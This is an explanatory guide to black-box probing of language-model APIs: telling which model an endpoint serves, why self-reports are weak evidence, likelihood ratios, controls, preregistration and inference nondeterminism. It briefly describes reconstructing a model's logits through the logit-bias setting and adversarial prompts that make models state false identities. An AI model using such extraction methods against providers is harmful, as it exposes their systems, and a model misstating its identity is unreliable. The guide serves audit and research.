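# How to tell whether probing a black-box language model reveals true information about it

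## What can be learned about a model from outside

Black-box probing means sending inputs to a language model and inferring facts about the model from its replies, without access to its files. Testers usually want to know which model it is, how large it is, what text it was trained on, or which earlier model it derives from. They choose each input, called a probe, because the reply should differ depending on whether some claim about the model is true.

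Most users of large language models can observe them only from outside, through an application programming interface (API) and often through several companies. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a market in which inference providers, resellers and aggregators stand between a model's creator and the finished application. OpenRouter, for example, is an aggregator that offers dozens of companies' models through one interface. The customer sends a model's name with a question and receives text. A provider could answer with a cheaper model and keep the difference in cost, and nothing in the exchange would prove which model had answered. Developers also release unfinished models on aggregators under invented names to collect feedback, and users then try to work out whose they are.

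### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. AI Engineer's *Tokenization* defines a token as one entry in the finite vocabulary of a tokenizer. The tokenizer is the program that converts text into a sequence of numbered entries and the model's output back into text. Different model families use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can be twelve tokens for one model and fourteen for another.

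The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, which training has adjusted. Given the tokens so far, a computer uses the weights to calculate one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the customer can often choose. Suppose the prompt asks for a random number and the only possible tokens are "42", "37" and "57", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 has the effect of doubling the gaps between the logits, which raises the probability of "42" to about 0.87. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. The software then samples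 one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A token's log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of its probability. For "42" at temperature 1 it is about −0.41.

A single reply is one draw from the distribution that characterises the model. Bruckner asked four models for a random number between 1 and 100, thirty times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o's answers spread over 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5's concentrated on 47, Llama 3.3's concentrated on 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. One reply of "42" would do little to distinguish GPT-4o from Qwen3-Max, but thirty in a row would be enough to tell them apart.

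The differences come from how the models were made. In pre-training, developers adjust a model's weights so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using examples of instructions with good answers, and people's preferences between answers. Bruckner attributes the answer patterns to both stages, to how each tokenizer splits the candidate answers, and to the sampling software. His account is reasonable, but he did not vary these factors one at a time, so a tester cannot tell from a distinctive pattern alone which factor produced it.

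### The weights and the endpoint

An endpoint is the service that answers requests under a model's name. It includes the weights and everything the provider adds around them. Providers choose the chips and the low-level routines (kernels) that do the arithmetic. Many quantize the weights, storing each number less precisely to save memory. They may also add a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and is normally hidden from the user.

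Many endpoints can serve the same set of weights. Bruckner calls a fixed set of weights a checkpoint and notes that aggregators list the same checkpoint under several names, such as a dated version, a free tier, or an alias ending in "-latest". The provider can also move the alias to a new checkpoint without changing the name.

These choices change the model's output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers offering the same model and found measurable deviations in 14 of 15 pairs, which it attributed to quantization and kernels. The effect remains even at temperature 0. At that setting, 90.4% of Bruckner's question-and-language combinations gave the same answer on every repetition within a single provider, but only 84.5% did when he pooled each model's providers. System prompts can change the output even more. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a prompt added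 by the provider can shift the wording enough that a tester who compares texts will wrongly accuse an honest provider of switching models.

This makes the sentence "this endpoint serves model X" less precise than it looks. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the honest case as an equation,

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x),$$

meaning that for every prompt $x$ the endpoint gives each possible reply $y$ the same probability as the advertised model would. Any departure counts as substitution, and a quantized copy of the right model is a departure. *API-TAIL* (2026) starts from the observation that honest providers have no single canonical way of running a model, so a fair test has to allow for a whole range of legitimate deployments. The two definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same endpoint. A tester has to decide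 beforehand whether X means a set of weights or a set of weights run in a particular way.

### What a tester can see

Text is always available, and some APIs also return logprobs, which give far more information per request. In the example above, a tester with logprobs could read the 0.24 probability of "37" from one reply, while a tester with only text would need about 200 replies to estimate it with a standard error of three percentage points.

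Access to logprobs depends on the company and changes over time. Cai and colleagues reported that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Google's Vertex AI for the top five, and Together.ai and Cohere for a single token, while Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock returned none. Providers have reason to be careful with logprobs, because researchers showed that they could reconstruct the full set of logits through a setting that lets customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. The logits can be used to work out internal measurements such as the hidden dimension, which is the width of the vectors the model computes with. After this finding, several major providers removed or restricted the setting.

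Replies also come with metadata. For each request, Bruckner logged the response time, the company that served it, the billed token counts and the model name that the server returned. Token counts can reveal work that the text does not show. Some flagship endpoints billed 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer and displayed no reasoning. He excluded these endpoints because he could not establish that the word came directly from the model rather than from a hidden reasoning stage. Response times help detect a provider that replays stored answers, since those replies would be identical and almost instant. He looked for such replies and found none. Some services also return a summary of the model's intermediate reasoning, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a check that relies on those summaries alone.

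The returned model name is the weakest evidence of these, because the provider's software can write the same name into the response whichever weights generated it. The name is still worth recording because it shows what the provider claimed on a given date.

### Why a self-report is not a reading of a specification

A self-report is any statement in a model's output about its own name, maker, size, training or instructions. A model answers "Which model are you?" by sampling tokens, just as it answers a request for a random number. The process described above includes no step that looks up a version number, so the content of the reply has to come from pre-training text, post-training or the system prompt.

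Pre-training text is mostly older than the model, so it contains a lot about earlier systems and usually little or nothing about the one in training. The information it provides therefore tends to be out of date or about other systems. *Know Thyself?* (2025) makes the related point that a model can often identify its family correctly even though its training did not clearly indicate its own name.

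Developers can fill the gap in post-training with examples that give the right name and maker, but they can also accidentally teach a model the wrong ones. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked several models of the time to identify themselves. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat answered accurately, but Mixtral-8x7B gave its name as BlenderBot 3.0, a Meta system, and OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as GPT-4. They thought the likely cause was fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on text written by other models that included those models' names, but they did not test this. Later models have made the same kind of mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and in *STEMMA* (2026) the wrong answers mostly pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

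The system prompt can override both kinds of training, and it is often the reason a self-report is correct. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports the common belief that the prompt behind the ChatGPT website opens by stating that the model is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. Requests through the API came without that opening, so the researchers had to add a line stating each model's identity. Cai and colleagues gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt falsely stating that they were LLaMA, from Meta. The replies generally followed it, though an occasional one still named Mistral.

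Models answer questions about technical details less accurately than questions about names. When Cai and colleagues asked about parameter counts and quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Providers commonly quantize a model after training, so the training data can't include what a particular provider later does to the weights. Unless the system prompt supplies this information, the model's answer about quantization is a guess.

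### Four grades of support

Evidence about a hidden model varies widely in strength, so fixed terms for each grade are useful. The table shows four grades applied to one claim.

| Grade | What the tester has | For the claim "this endpoint serves model X" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A bare assertion | The price list, the returned model name or a self-report gives the name X |
| Consistent | Evidence that fits the claim but fits a rival too | The endpoint accepts prompts as long as X does, and so do other models |
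| Corroborated | Independent measurements that disfavour the rivals | Token counts and answer distributions both match a trusted copy of X and differ from the likely substitutes |
| Confirmed | A matching record from outside the probes | The developer identifies the endpoint's model as X, or the operator's deployment records do |

Several assertions from the same source do not merit a higher grade of evidence than one. For example, a provider can write the price list, the model name that the API returns, and the system prompt that shapes what the model says about itself.

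People most often go wrong by treating evidence that is merely consistent with a claim as if it corroborated the claim. On March 11, 2026, a free model with no named developer appeared on OpenRouter as Hunter Alpha, and many developers took it to be DeepSeek V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had not yet released. NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing* described the evidence. The model's profile page listed a trillion parameters and room for a million tokens in one interaction, as press reports expected of V4. The self-reported training cutoff was May 2025 for both Hunter Alpha and DeepSeek's own chatbot. One engineer considered the model's reasoning style the strongest signal. All four pieces of evidence could also fit another company's large model. A tester named Umur Ozkul correctly disagreed that it was DeepSeek's, because it handled tokens differently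 from DeepSeek's existing systems. A week after the launch, The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported Xiaomi's announcement that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro.

Self-reports from a later anonymous model, Ox Alpha, did not help identify it. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* got wording from the model's output in which the system prompt required it to identify itself strictly as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organization. That wording is itself a self-report, so on its own it counts only as stated. Some users suspected Microsoft. Others, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*, linked the model's tokenizer and technical behaviour to GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Tokenizer evidence is stronger than a matching specification because an instruction about identity does not change how a tokenizer splits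 text. If two such measurements are independent and Microsoft's models would have failed both, the claim "this endpoint serves a GLM model" is corroborated.

The evidence would not justify the narrower claim that this endpoint serves GLM-5.3-Flash, since GLM relatives may share a tokenizer. It also would not rule out another company's model built on GLM weights. Other model families have been reused this way. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, after users spotted references to Kimi, the coding company Cursor confirmed that its Composer 2 started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor attributed only about a quarter of the final model's compute to the base, so Composer 2 is a descendant of Kimi rather than Kimi itself.

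Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha had been a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights. TechNode reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. Such information is independent of the probes, so it serves as ground truth and raises the claim to confirmed. Anyone can also run the earlier probes on the published weights to see what results they should have given. But a confirmation applies only to a particular service over a particular period. A preview build may differ from the weights released later, and *API-TAIL* points out that a provider serving the right model today can send a fraction of its requests to a cheaper one.

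## Setting the expected response before the probe is sent

Testers can avoid the mistake made over Hunter Alpha, where the evidence fitted rival models as well as DeepSeek V4, by working in this order:

1. State the claim and its rivals. For "this endpoint serves model X", the rivals might be a cheaper model from the same family, a quantized copy of X, and another company's model.
2. Write down the reply that each of them predicts, with a probability where possible.
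3. Keep only the probes on which the predictions differ.
4. Fix the scoring rule and the number of trials, including what to do with refusals and unreadable replies.
5. Run the probes on models whose identity is already certain.
6. Query the target.

The choice of scoring rule can change the result a lot. *STEMMA* measured how often models gave a false identity under prompts written to confuse them, using a strict rule that counted only direct false statements and a lenient one that also counted hedged guesses and role play. MiniMax-M2.5's rate was 82% under the strict rule and 96% under the lenient one, and Qwen3.5-Plus's was 74% and 92%. Both rules are defensible, so a tester who chose between them after reading the replies could report whichever number suited the claim.

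The probe also has to measure what the claim is about, which researchers call construct validity. For example, asking a model who made it measures which name it gives, while the claim concerns who trained it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also found that 21.1% required a particular output format, which can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A tester who demands one-word replies runs the same risk, and can check for it by first trying the format on an unrelated question.

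### Where the expected response comes from

The most direct source of an expected response is a reference model, a model of known identity that answers the same probes. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) built reference profiles for 94 models from their one-word answers to everyday questions. This approach assumes that the reference is the model it is supposed to be and runs under conditions similar to the target's. Both assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. Parikh collected his profiles through OpenRouter, which chose the provider for each request. He later estimated that 17% of the answers in his profile of Mistral Small 3.2 came from an endpoint that his audit had flagged as a mismatch. When he rebuilt the profiles using only endpoints that had passed the audit, the four mismatches he had found remained, so the contamination had not caused them.

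Often the tester has no copy of the target to compare against, or wants to know a property such as its size rather than its name. A calibration set, which is a group of models with known properties, can help. The tester scores these models, learns how the score relates to the property, and applies that relation to the target. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, gave models about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they thought their last answer was correct. They trained a linear classifier on the probability of "yes" for each question to tell models apart, including models of different sizes. This method can work even when the answers are false, as long as they differ between models in a regular way.

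Using a calibration set assumes that the target resembles the models in the set. The answers to the questions that Sam and colleagues used depended on more than the weights. On one question set, the same kind of classifier separated ordinary copies of GPT-4o-mini from copies with a system prompt telling them to answer wrongly, with about 93% accuracy. A system prompt unknown to the tester could therefore make a target's responses differ from those expected from its weights. The published parameter estimates for closed models, which are disputed, also depend on the assumption that the target resembles the calibration models.

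A tester can predict some responses from a mathematical constraint, without needing a similar model. In a standard language model, the last step multiplies a vector of $d$ numbers by a fixed matrix to produce the logits, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. However many prompts the tester sends, the resulting lists of logits can vary in at most $d$ independent directions. If 10,000 complete lists vary in only 4,096 directions, the tester can infer that $d$ is 4,096. This assumes that the model has the standard final step and that the API returns accurate, complete logits, which few APIs do. Constraints like this give the most precise predictions, but only about a few properties, which don't include the model's name or maker.

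### How much one reply should change a belief

The likelihood ratio (LR) expresses how well a reply separates a claim from its rival:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{rival is true})}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds on the claim:

$$\text{odds after the reply} = \text{odds before the reply} \times \text{LR}$$

In an invented example, a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that an endpoint runs one of maker A's models before sending any probe. That probability, the prior, corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A's models name A 95% of the time when asked who made them, and other models name A 12% of the time. The endpoint names A. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.12, about 7.9, gives new odds of about 1.98, which is a probability of 1.98/2.98, or 66%.

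The 12% is a realistic order of size. In *Just Ask*, five of the 41 models falsely claimed OpenAI as their developer.

The table applies the same calculation to other replies, again with invented numbers and a prior of 20%.

| Reply | Probability from A's models | Probability from other models | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the endpoint runs A's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A | 95% | 12% | 7.9 | 66% |
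| Does not name A | 5% | 88% | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| Accepts a very long prompt | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |

A's models pass the long-prompt test as reliably as they name their maker, but the test is nearly useless for identifying them because almost all other makers' models pass it too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows the same problem in safety tests where people try to elicit harmful output. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its result is no evidence of whether a model is safe. Reporting only the success rate on unsafe models would hide this.

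The rival's probability needs more care than it usually gets, because the 12% is an average over all the other models the endpoint might be running. If the most plausible rival is a particular model that names A 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, and the probability rises only from 20% to 23%. People can also disagree about the prior. With the 12% average, a prior of 50% would rise to 89%. Reporting the likelihood ratio separately lets readers apply it to their own prior.

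### Why ten repeats add little

The likelihood ratios from asking the same question ten times can be multiplied only if the answers are independent. If they were, ten answers naming A would give a likelihood ratio of about 970 million, and the tester would be almost certain.

That calculation assumes that each misnaming is independent of the others. Suppose instead that 95% of A's own models always name A, while 12% of other models always name A and the rest never do. Ten answers naming A are then exactly as probable as one, so the likelihood ratio stays at 7.9 and the probability at 66%. The nine extra answers show that the model habitually names A, but a model that did so falsely would have given the same answers.

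Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a few rivals that always name A limit what repeating the probe can achieve. If they make up a share $h$ of the rivals, no number of repeats can raise the likelihood ratio above $1/h$. With $h$ at 5%, the ratio can't exceed 20, so repeats can't raise a prior of 20% above about 83%.

Whether a model misnames itself seems to depend largely on the particular model. *STEMMA* ran ten separate conversations for each prompt and found strict misnaming rates from near zero for GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. Such a wide range is hard to explain if every model has a similar chance of misnaming itself on each question. Even neighbouring versions differed, with Kimi-K2.5 giving a direct false identity in 61% of conversations and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%. These prompts were adversarial, so the rates would not apply to a plain question.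 Models can also be consistently correct. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, four reasoning models named their own family correctly in 314 of 320 trials, which is strong evidence about those four models but weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

Exact version names are less stable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) set three traps that asked AI agents for a model name. It collected 16,925 declarations from 15 models, each running in four harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent). Of these declarations, 7,854 were wrong, and the wrong ones contained 452 distinct names. There were only 180 combinations of model, harness and trap, so some models must have changed their false name between runs. A tester therefore can't assume that repeated answers are either fully dependent or fully independent, and has to measure the dependence for the question in use.

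Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If a tester asks each model $m$ times and answers from the same model have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of answers. Ten answers from one model with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 5.3. Kaur warns that this is an approximation for variances, so testers should not put the reduced number into an exact confidence interval as if it were a real sample size.

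Counting dependent observations as independent is known as pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that handles a million packets in one run with one random seed, which counts as only one replication. The guide recommends summarizing each independent run in a single number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. For a claim about how often models misname themselves, each model counts as one run. This usually leaves a small sample, which can make statistical tests less reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time on panels of 11 to 20 models.

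Repetition is still useful when the tester wants to measure the habit itself. For example, testing whether an endpoint's random numbers have the same distribution as a reference model's requires many draws. Repeats also reduce noise from the service. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had a model rank ten candidate solutions and found that an identical request produced the same ranking the next day only 78% of the time. Their simulations suggest that combining five rankings into one would raise agreement to about 98%.

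Averaging calls can't remove a bias they all share. In an earlier version of Zhu and Zhang's test, the model answered A or B to indicate whether a solution was correct, and the choice of which letter meant "correct" shifted the results about as much as the real differences between solutions. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked each question twice, once with each assignment of letters, and averaged the two results.

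### Controls and blind scoring

The 95% and 12% in the worked example were invented. In a real test, these figures come from controls, which are runs where the tester already knows the right answer. A positive control contains what the method should detect, and a negative control lacks it. If the claim is that an endpoint runs A's model, the positive controls are A's models and the negative controls are rival models, especially those most likely to be confused with A's.

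Controls need to run under the same conditions as the target. In Parikh's audit, an endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 gave answers closest to those of the older Kimi K2. It answered without reasoning first, while other providers' Kimi K2.5 endpoints reasoned on every call. Parikh turned reasoning off at those other endpoints and repeated the probes. All three that returned usable answers were then also identified as Kimi K2. The suspicious result was therefore consistent with both the genuine model with reasoning off and the older model. Without this control, a difference in configuration could easily have been mistaken for a substitution.

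Testers can easily overlook another control, which is an honest endpoint with added instructions. Parikh cites a finding from *AgentProv* that two statistical tests for substitution wrongly rejected honest models with an injected system prompt 67% and 53% of the time. The tests would have seemed far more reliable to someone who tried them only on honest endpoints without such a prompt.

Controls also show where to put the threshold. Zhu and Zhang decided in advance that their instrument would pass only if repeated requests agreed 99% of the time. When they later measured four providers, typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%, so no endpoint they tested could have passed. The model name, fingerprint field and finish reason in the response metadata were identical in all 100 repeated pairs, even though the ranking changed in 22 of them. A tester who used the same threshold to detect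 substitution would have wrongly concluded that the model had been replaced when comparing an endpoint with itself.

One recommended procedure is to run a small pilot to measure the noise, then simulate the test on healthy and faulty instruments. The threshold is fixed only if healthy instruments pass at least 90% of the time and faulty ones at most 10%. The pilot that exposed the problem cost 3 yuan, while the two campaigns had used 52,988 request attempts.

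A positive control shows only whether a probe can detect the kind of difference that control contains. Zhu and Zhang also inserted errors of known size into solutions and found that the model's scores depended more on the type of error than on its size. Similarly, a probe that reliably detects a swap between two companies' models might still miss a quantized copy, so the controls should include a quantized copy if quantization is a rival explanation.

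Scoring should be blind wherever it requires judgement. Parikh queried ten models through the hosting company DeepInfra under random code names, and the scorer recorded a guess for each before reading the key. All ten guesses were right. Because of the blinding, the scorer could not have interpreted an ambiguous answer to fit the known identity. The test answers may still not be fully independent of the earlier reference answers, because OpenRouter may have sent some of the reference requests to DeepInfra as well.

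*STEMMA* used a language model as a judge and instructed it to compare each reply with the probed model's true identity. Knowing the answer could bias the judge in borderline cases, such as hedged guesses. In a blind version, the judge would only record the name given in each reply, and a program could then compare that name with the key.

### Small samples and many comparisons

A perfect score on a few controls is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a method makes no errors in ten independent trials. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

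$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

so an error rate of 26% remains possible at the one-sided 95% level. Parikh reports the accuracy behind his ten correct guesses as 69% to 100%, which leaves room for an error rate of 31%. His figure is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% in each tail. Lowering the one-sided bound to 5% takes 59 trials without an error, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

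These bounds also limit the likelihood ratio. If a probe gives the right result on ten positive controls and ten negative ones, the data are still compatible with a detection rate as low as 74% and a false alarm rate as high as 26%, which would make the ratio only about 2.9. A positive result would then raise a 20% prior to about 42%. Twenty controls are too few to establish that the probe is better than this, though the tester may well believe it is.

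Rates taken from the literature have the same weakness. Five of 41 models falsely claimed to be from OpenAI, a rate of 12% with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 26%. The worked example gives 66% with the 12% rate, but anywhere from 48% to 85% across that interval.

Testing many endpoints creates a different problem. If 96 honest endpoints each face a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the tester should expect about five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is over 99% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests and would require a p-value below about 0.0005. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the endpoint were honest.)

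Parikh compared 96 endpoints with other providers' endpoints for the same models and used the less severe Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The tester then flags the endpoints at ranks 1 to $k$. On average, no more than about 5% of the flags should be false alarms. Parikh flagged 22 endpoints, so about one false alarm would be unsurprising. Bonferroni would not have worked with his design, because he calculated each p-value from 1,000 random shuffles of the data, which can't properly support a p-value below about 0.001.

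The correction accounts for chance but doesn't establish why an endpoint was flagged. Eighteen of the 22 flagged endpoints still resembled the advertised model more than any other, which suggests that most flags reflected differences in how providers ran the same model. The comparison groups also included the mismatched endpoints, which could make an endpoint serving the advertised model look unusual.

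Searching a long list of candidates for the closest match has a related weakness. Some model will always be the closest, even if the true one is missing. Parikh notes that his method assigns an unseen model to its nearest relative and that he has not tested a way to reject all the candidates. A test therefore needs "none of these" as a possible answer from the start, and controls drawn from models outside the list.

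### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Even a tester who corrects for every reported comparison can be misled by the unreported ones. In the invented example, the tester might try ten wordings of the question and report only one that made the endpoint name A. If a rival has a 12% chance of naming A on each wording, independently, it has a 72% chance of naming A at least once. One of A's models would almost certainly do so. The likelihood ratio then falls from 7.9 to about 1.4, and the probability that the endpoint runs A's model is about 26%, not the 66% that a reader who sees only the successful wording would calculate.

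Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied this kind of selection on tasks where there was nothing to find. They gave 20 models 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which ones an AI had written. They tried 11 configurations of wording, format and sampling settings. In 23 combinations of model and configuration, the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Changing the format alone could change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when a plain prompt presented them one at a time, but 13% when they came in batches of ten.

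In Thomas and colleagues' second task, models had to choose which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day was correct about half the time, but in 44 combinations the model chose it at least 53% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the configurations changed the models' behaviour, since a three-point difference on 100 items is well within chance, and only two combinations reached the 59% that a conventional test would require. Even so, a selective researcher could find apparent support in any of the 44. When Thomas and colleagues tried the same configurations on the next model to be released, the false result disappeared in 17 of the 23 cases from the first task and 32 of the 44 from the second.

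Adaptive questioning can have a similar effect. To save money, *STEMMA* also tried a shorter procedure that ran every prompt in two conversations and then favoured the prompts that had already produced false identities. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the resulting percentage would overstate how often the model misnames itself across the full set of prompts. Kaur argues that when an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the previous reply, the whole campaign is a single trial. Repeating it means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

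The usual protection is preregistration, which means recording a timestamped plan before collecting the data. For a probe of an endpoint, the plan should contain the exact prompts, sampling settings, number of trials, scoring formula, threshold and definition of an invalid reply. Thomas and colleagues, for example, repeated each invalid request once with the same settings before excluding it, and they discarded a model's results if more than half of its replies were invalid. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that the plan should list which comparisons the correction for multiple testing will cover. Otherwise, a researcher can shrink the list later to rescue a result.

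If the plan combines several replies into one measurement, it should fix how many replies to collect and how to combine them. Zhu and Zhang keep every reply. They rule out repeating a request until the answers agree, dropping replies that disagree, and choosing to use a majority vote after the replies are in. They also preregistered a threshold that could not be reached, which is why the pilot has to come before the plan.

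Testers can still explore by trying wordings freely on models they know, choosing the ones that work, and then measuring the error rates on different models or fresh replies. Parikh used half of each model's answers to choose the most useful questions and the other half to score them, then swapped the halves. The two selections shared only four of their first ten questions, so the choice depended heavily on which answers happened to be in the sample. A tester who finds an unexpected pattern in the target's replies can write it down as a new claim, along with rival explanations, and send new probes to test it.

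## Separating the model from the service that delivers it

A probe passes through several layers before it reaches the weights. An aggregator such as OpenRouter chooses a provider. The provider's software formats the message with a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and may add instructions before the message. The server then batches the message with other customers' requests and runs the model on whatever hardware is free, often with quantized weights. Each layer can change the reply while the model stays the same, and a tester who overlooks this will attribute the change to the model. The variation can also hide a real difference between two models.

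### Why identical requests get different replies

At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same request should produce the same text, but on most services it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

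The order in which a language model adds numbers depends on how busy the server is. The server processes many requests together as a batch, and the kernels divide the batch among the chip's cores. Each core can calculate a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial results at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the logits. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't control who else is using the server.

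The change is usually too small to affect the text. But when two tokens have almost equal logits, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature 0 and requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Those kernels are slower. On a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

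The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and is not a general rate. Testers can learn more from where the replies first differ, because a longer reply contains more close choices between tokens that rounding can change. *Defeating Nondeterminism* tested a model that answers without reasoning first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version affects reasoning models most, since small differences in early tokens spread through the reasoning. Short replies are less likely to vary, but even Bruckner's one-word answers at temperature 0 varied within a single provider in about a tenth of his question-and-language combinations.

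### How much replies vary on commercial services

Zhu and Zhang sent 100 ranking requests to a commercial endpoint and repeated each one byte for byte at least 24 hours later. They found 78% agreement between the two runs.

That figure depends heavily on how agreement is measured. The same solution came first in 95 of the 100 pairs. A ranking of ten contains 45 comparisons between two solutions, and 98.6% of these comparisons agreed. In half of the 22 pairs whose full rankings disagreed, the only difference was a swap of two neighbouring solutions, which changes just one comparison. For a probe that uses only the first choice, the 95% figure is the relevant one.

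Waiting overnight made little difference to how often replies agreed. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests five times on each of two days, the median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Over five more days in August 2026, the medians were 81.5% and 81.0%, respectively. Same-day medians ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing in the records predicted which day would be the least stable. A reply that changes overnight is therefore weak evidence of a new model unless replies change less often within one afternoon.

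Metadata did not help predict the variation. Some APIs return a "system fingerprint", a code the provider assigns to its configuration, which is unrelated to fingerprints made from replies. OpenAI's endpoint returned 19 different codes in one day. Pairs of replies with the same code agreed 85.4% of the time, slightly less often than pairs with different codes (88.4%). DeepSeek's endpoint always returned the same code, yet its rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time.

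A tester can run an open-weight model on a private server, but this may not remove all the variation. When Zhu and Zhang ran one with batch-invariant kernels and excluded malformed replies, repeated rankings disagreed about 1% of the time on a quiet server and about 11% of the time with eight other streams of requests running. The 11% rate is close to that of the most stable commercial endpoints they tested. Thinking Machines obtained perfect agreement with such kernels, so the result seems to depend on the software and hardware used. A tester should measure the stability of a self-hosted reference under load before relying on it.

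### Text the tester did not send

*AgentProv* measured how often adding a system prompt causes a model to be mistaken for a different one. The researchers ran five small open-weight models without a system prompt and with each of three prompts. They kept the weights and settings fixed, so any finding of a different model was a false alarm.

They compared three tests. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares the wording of many completions, and the rank-based uniformity test (RUT) compares how a trusted copy of the model ranks the tokens in them. The third, their own, is based on the model's choice of tools.

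| System message added | False alarms, MET | False alarms, RUT | False alarms, tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The totals are rough estimates because the 15 trials involve only five models, all with fewer than two billion parameters. The added messages are still the likely cause, because when the researchers compared 36 models with themselves without adding a message, MET gave no false alarms and RUT gave two.

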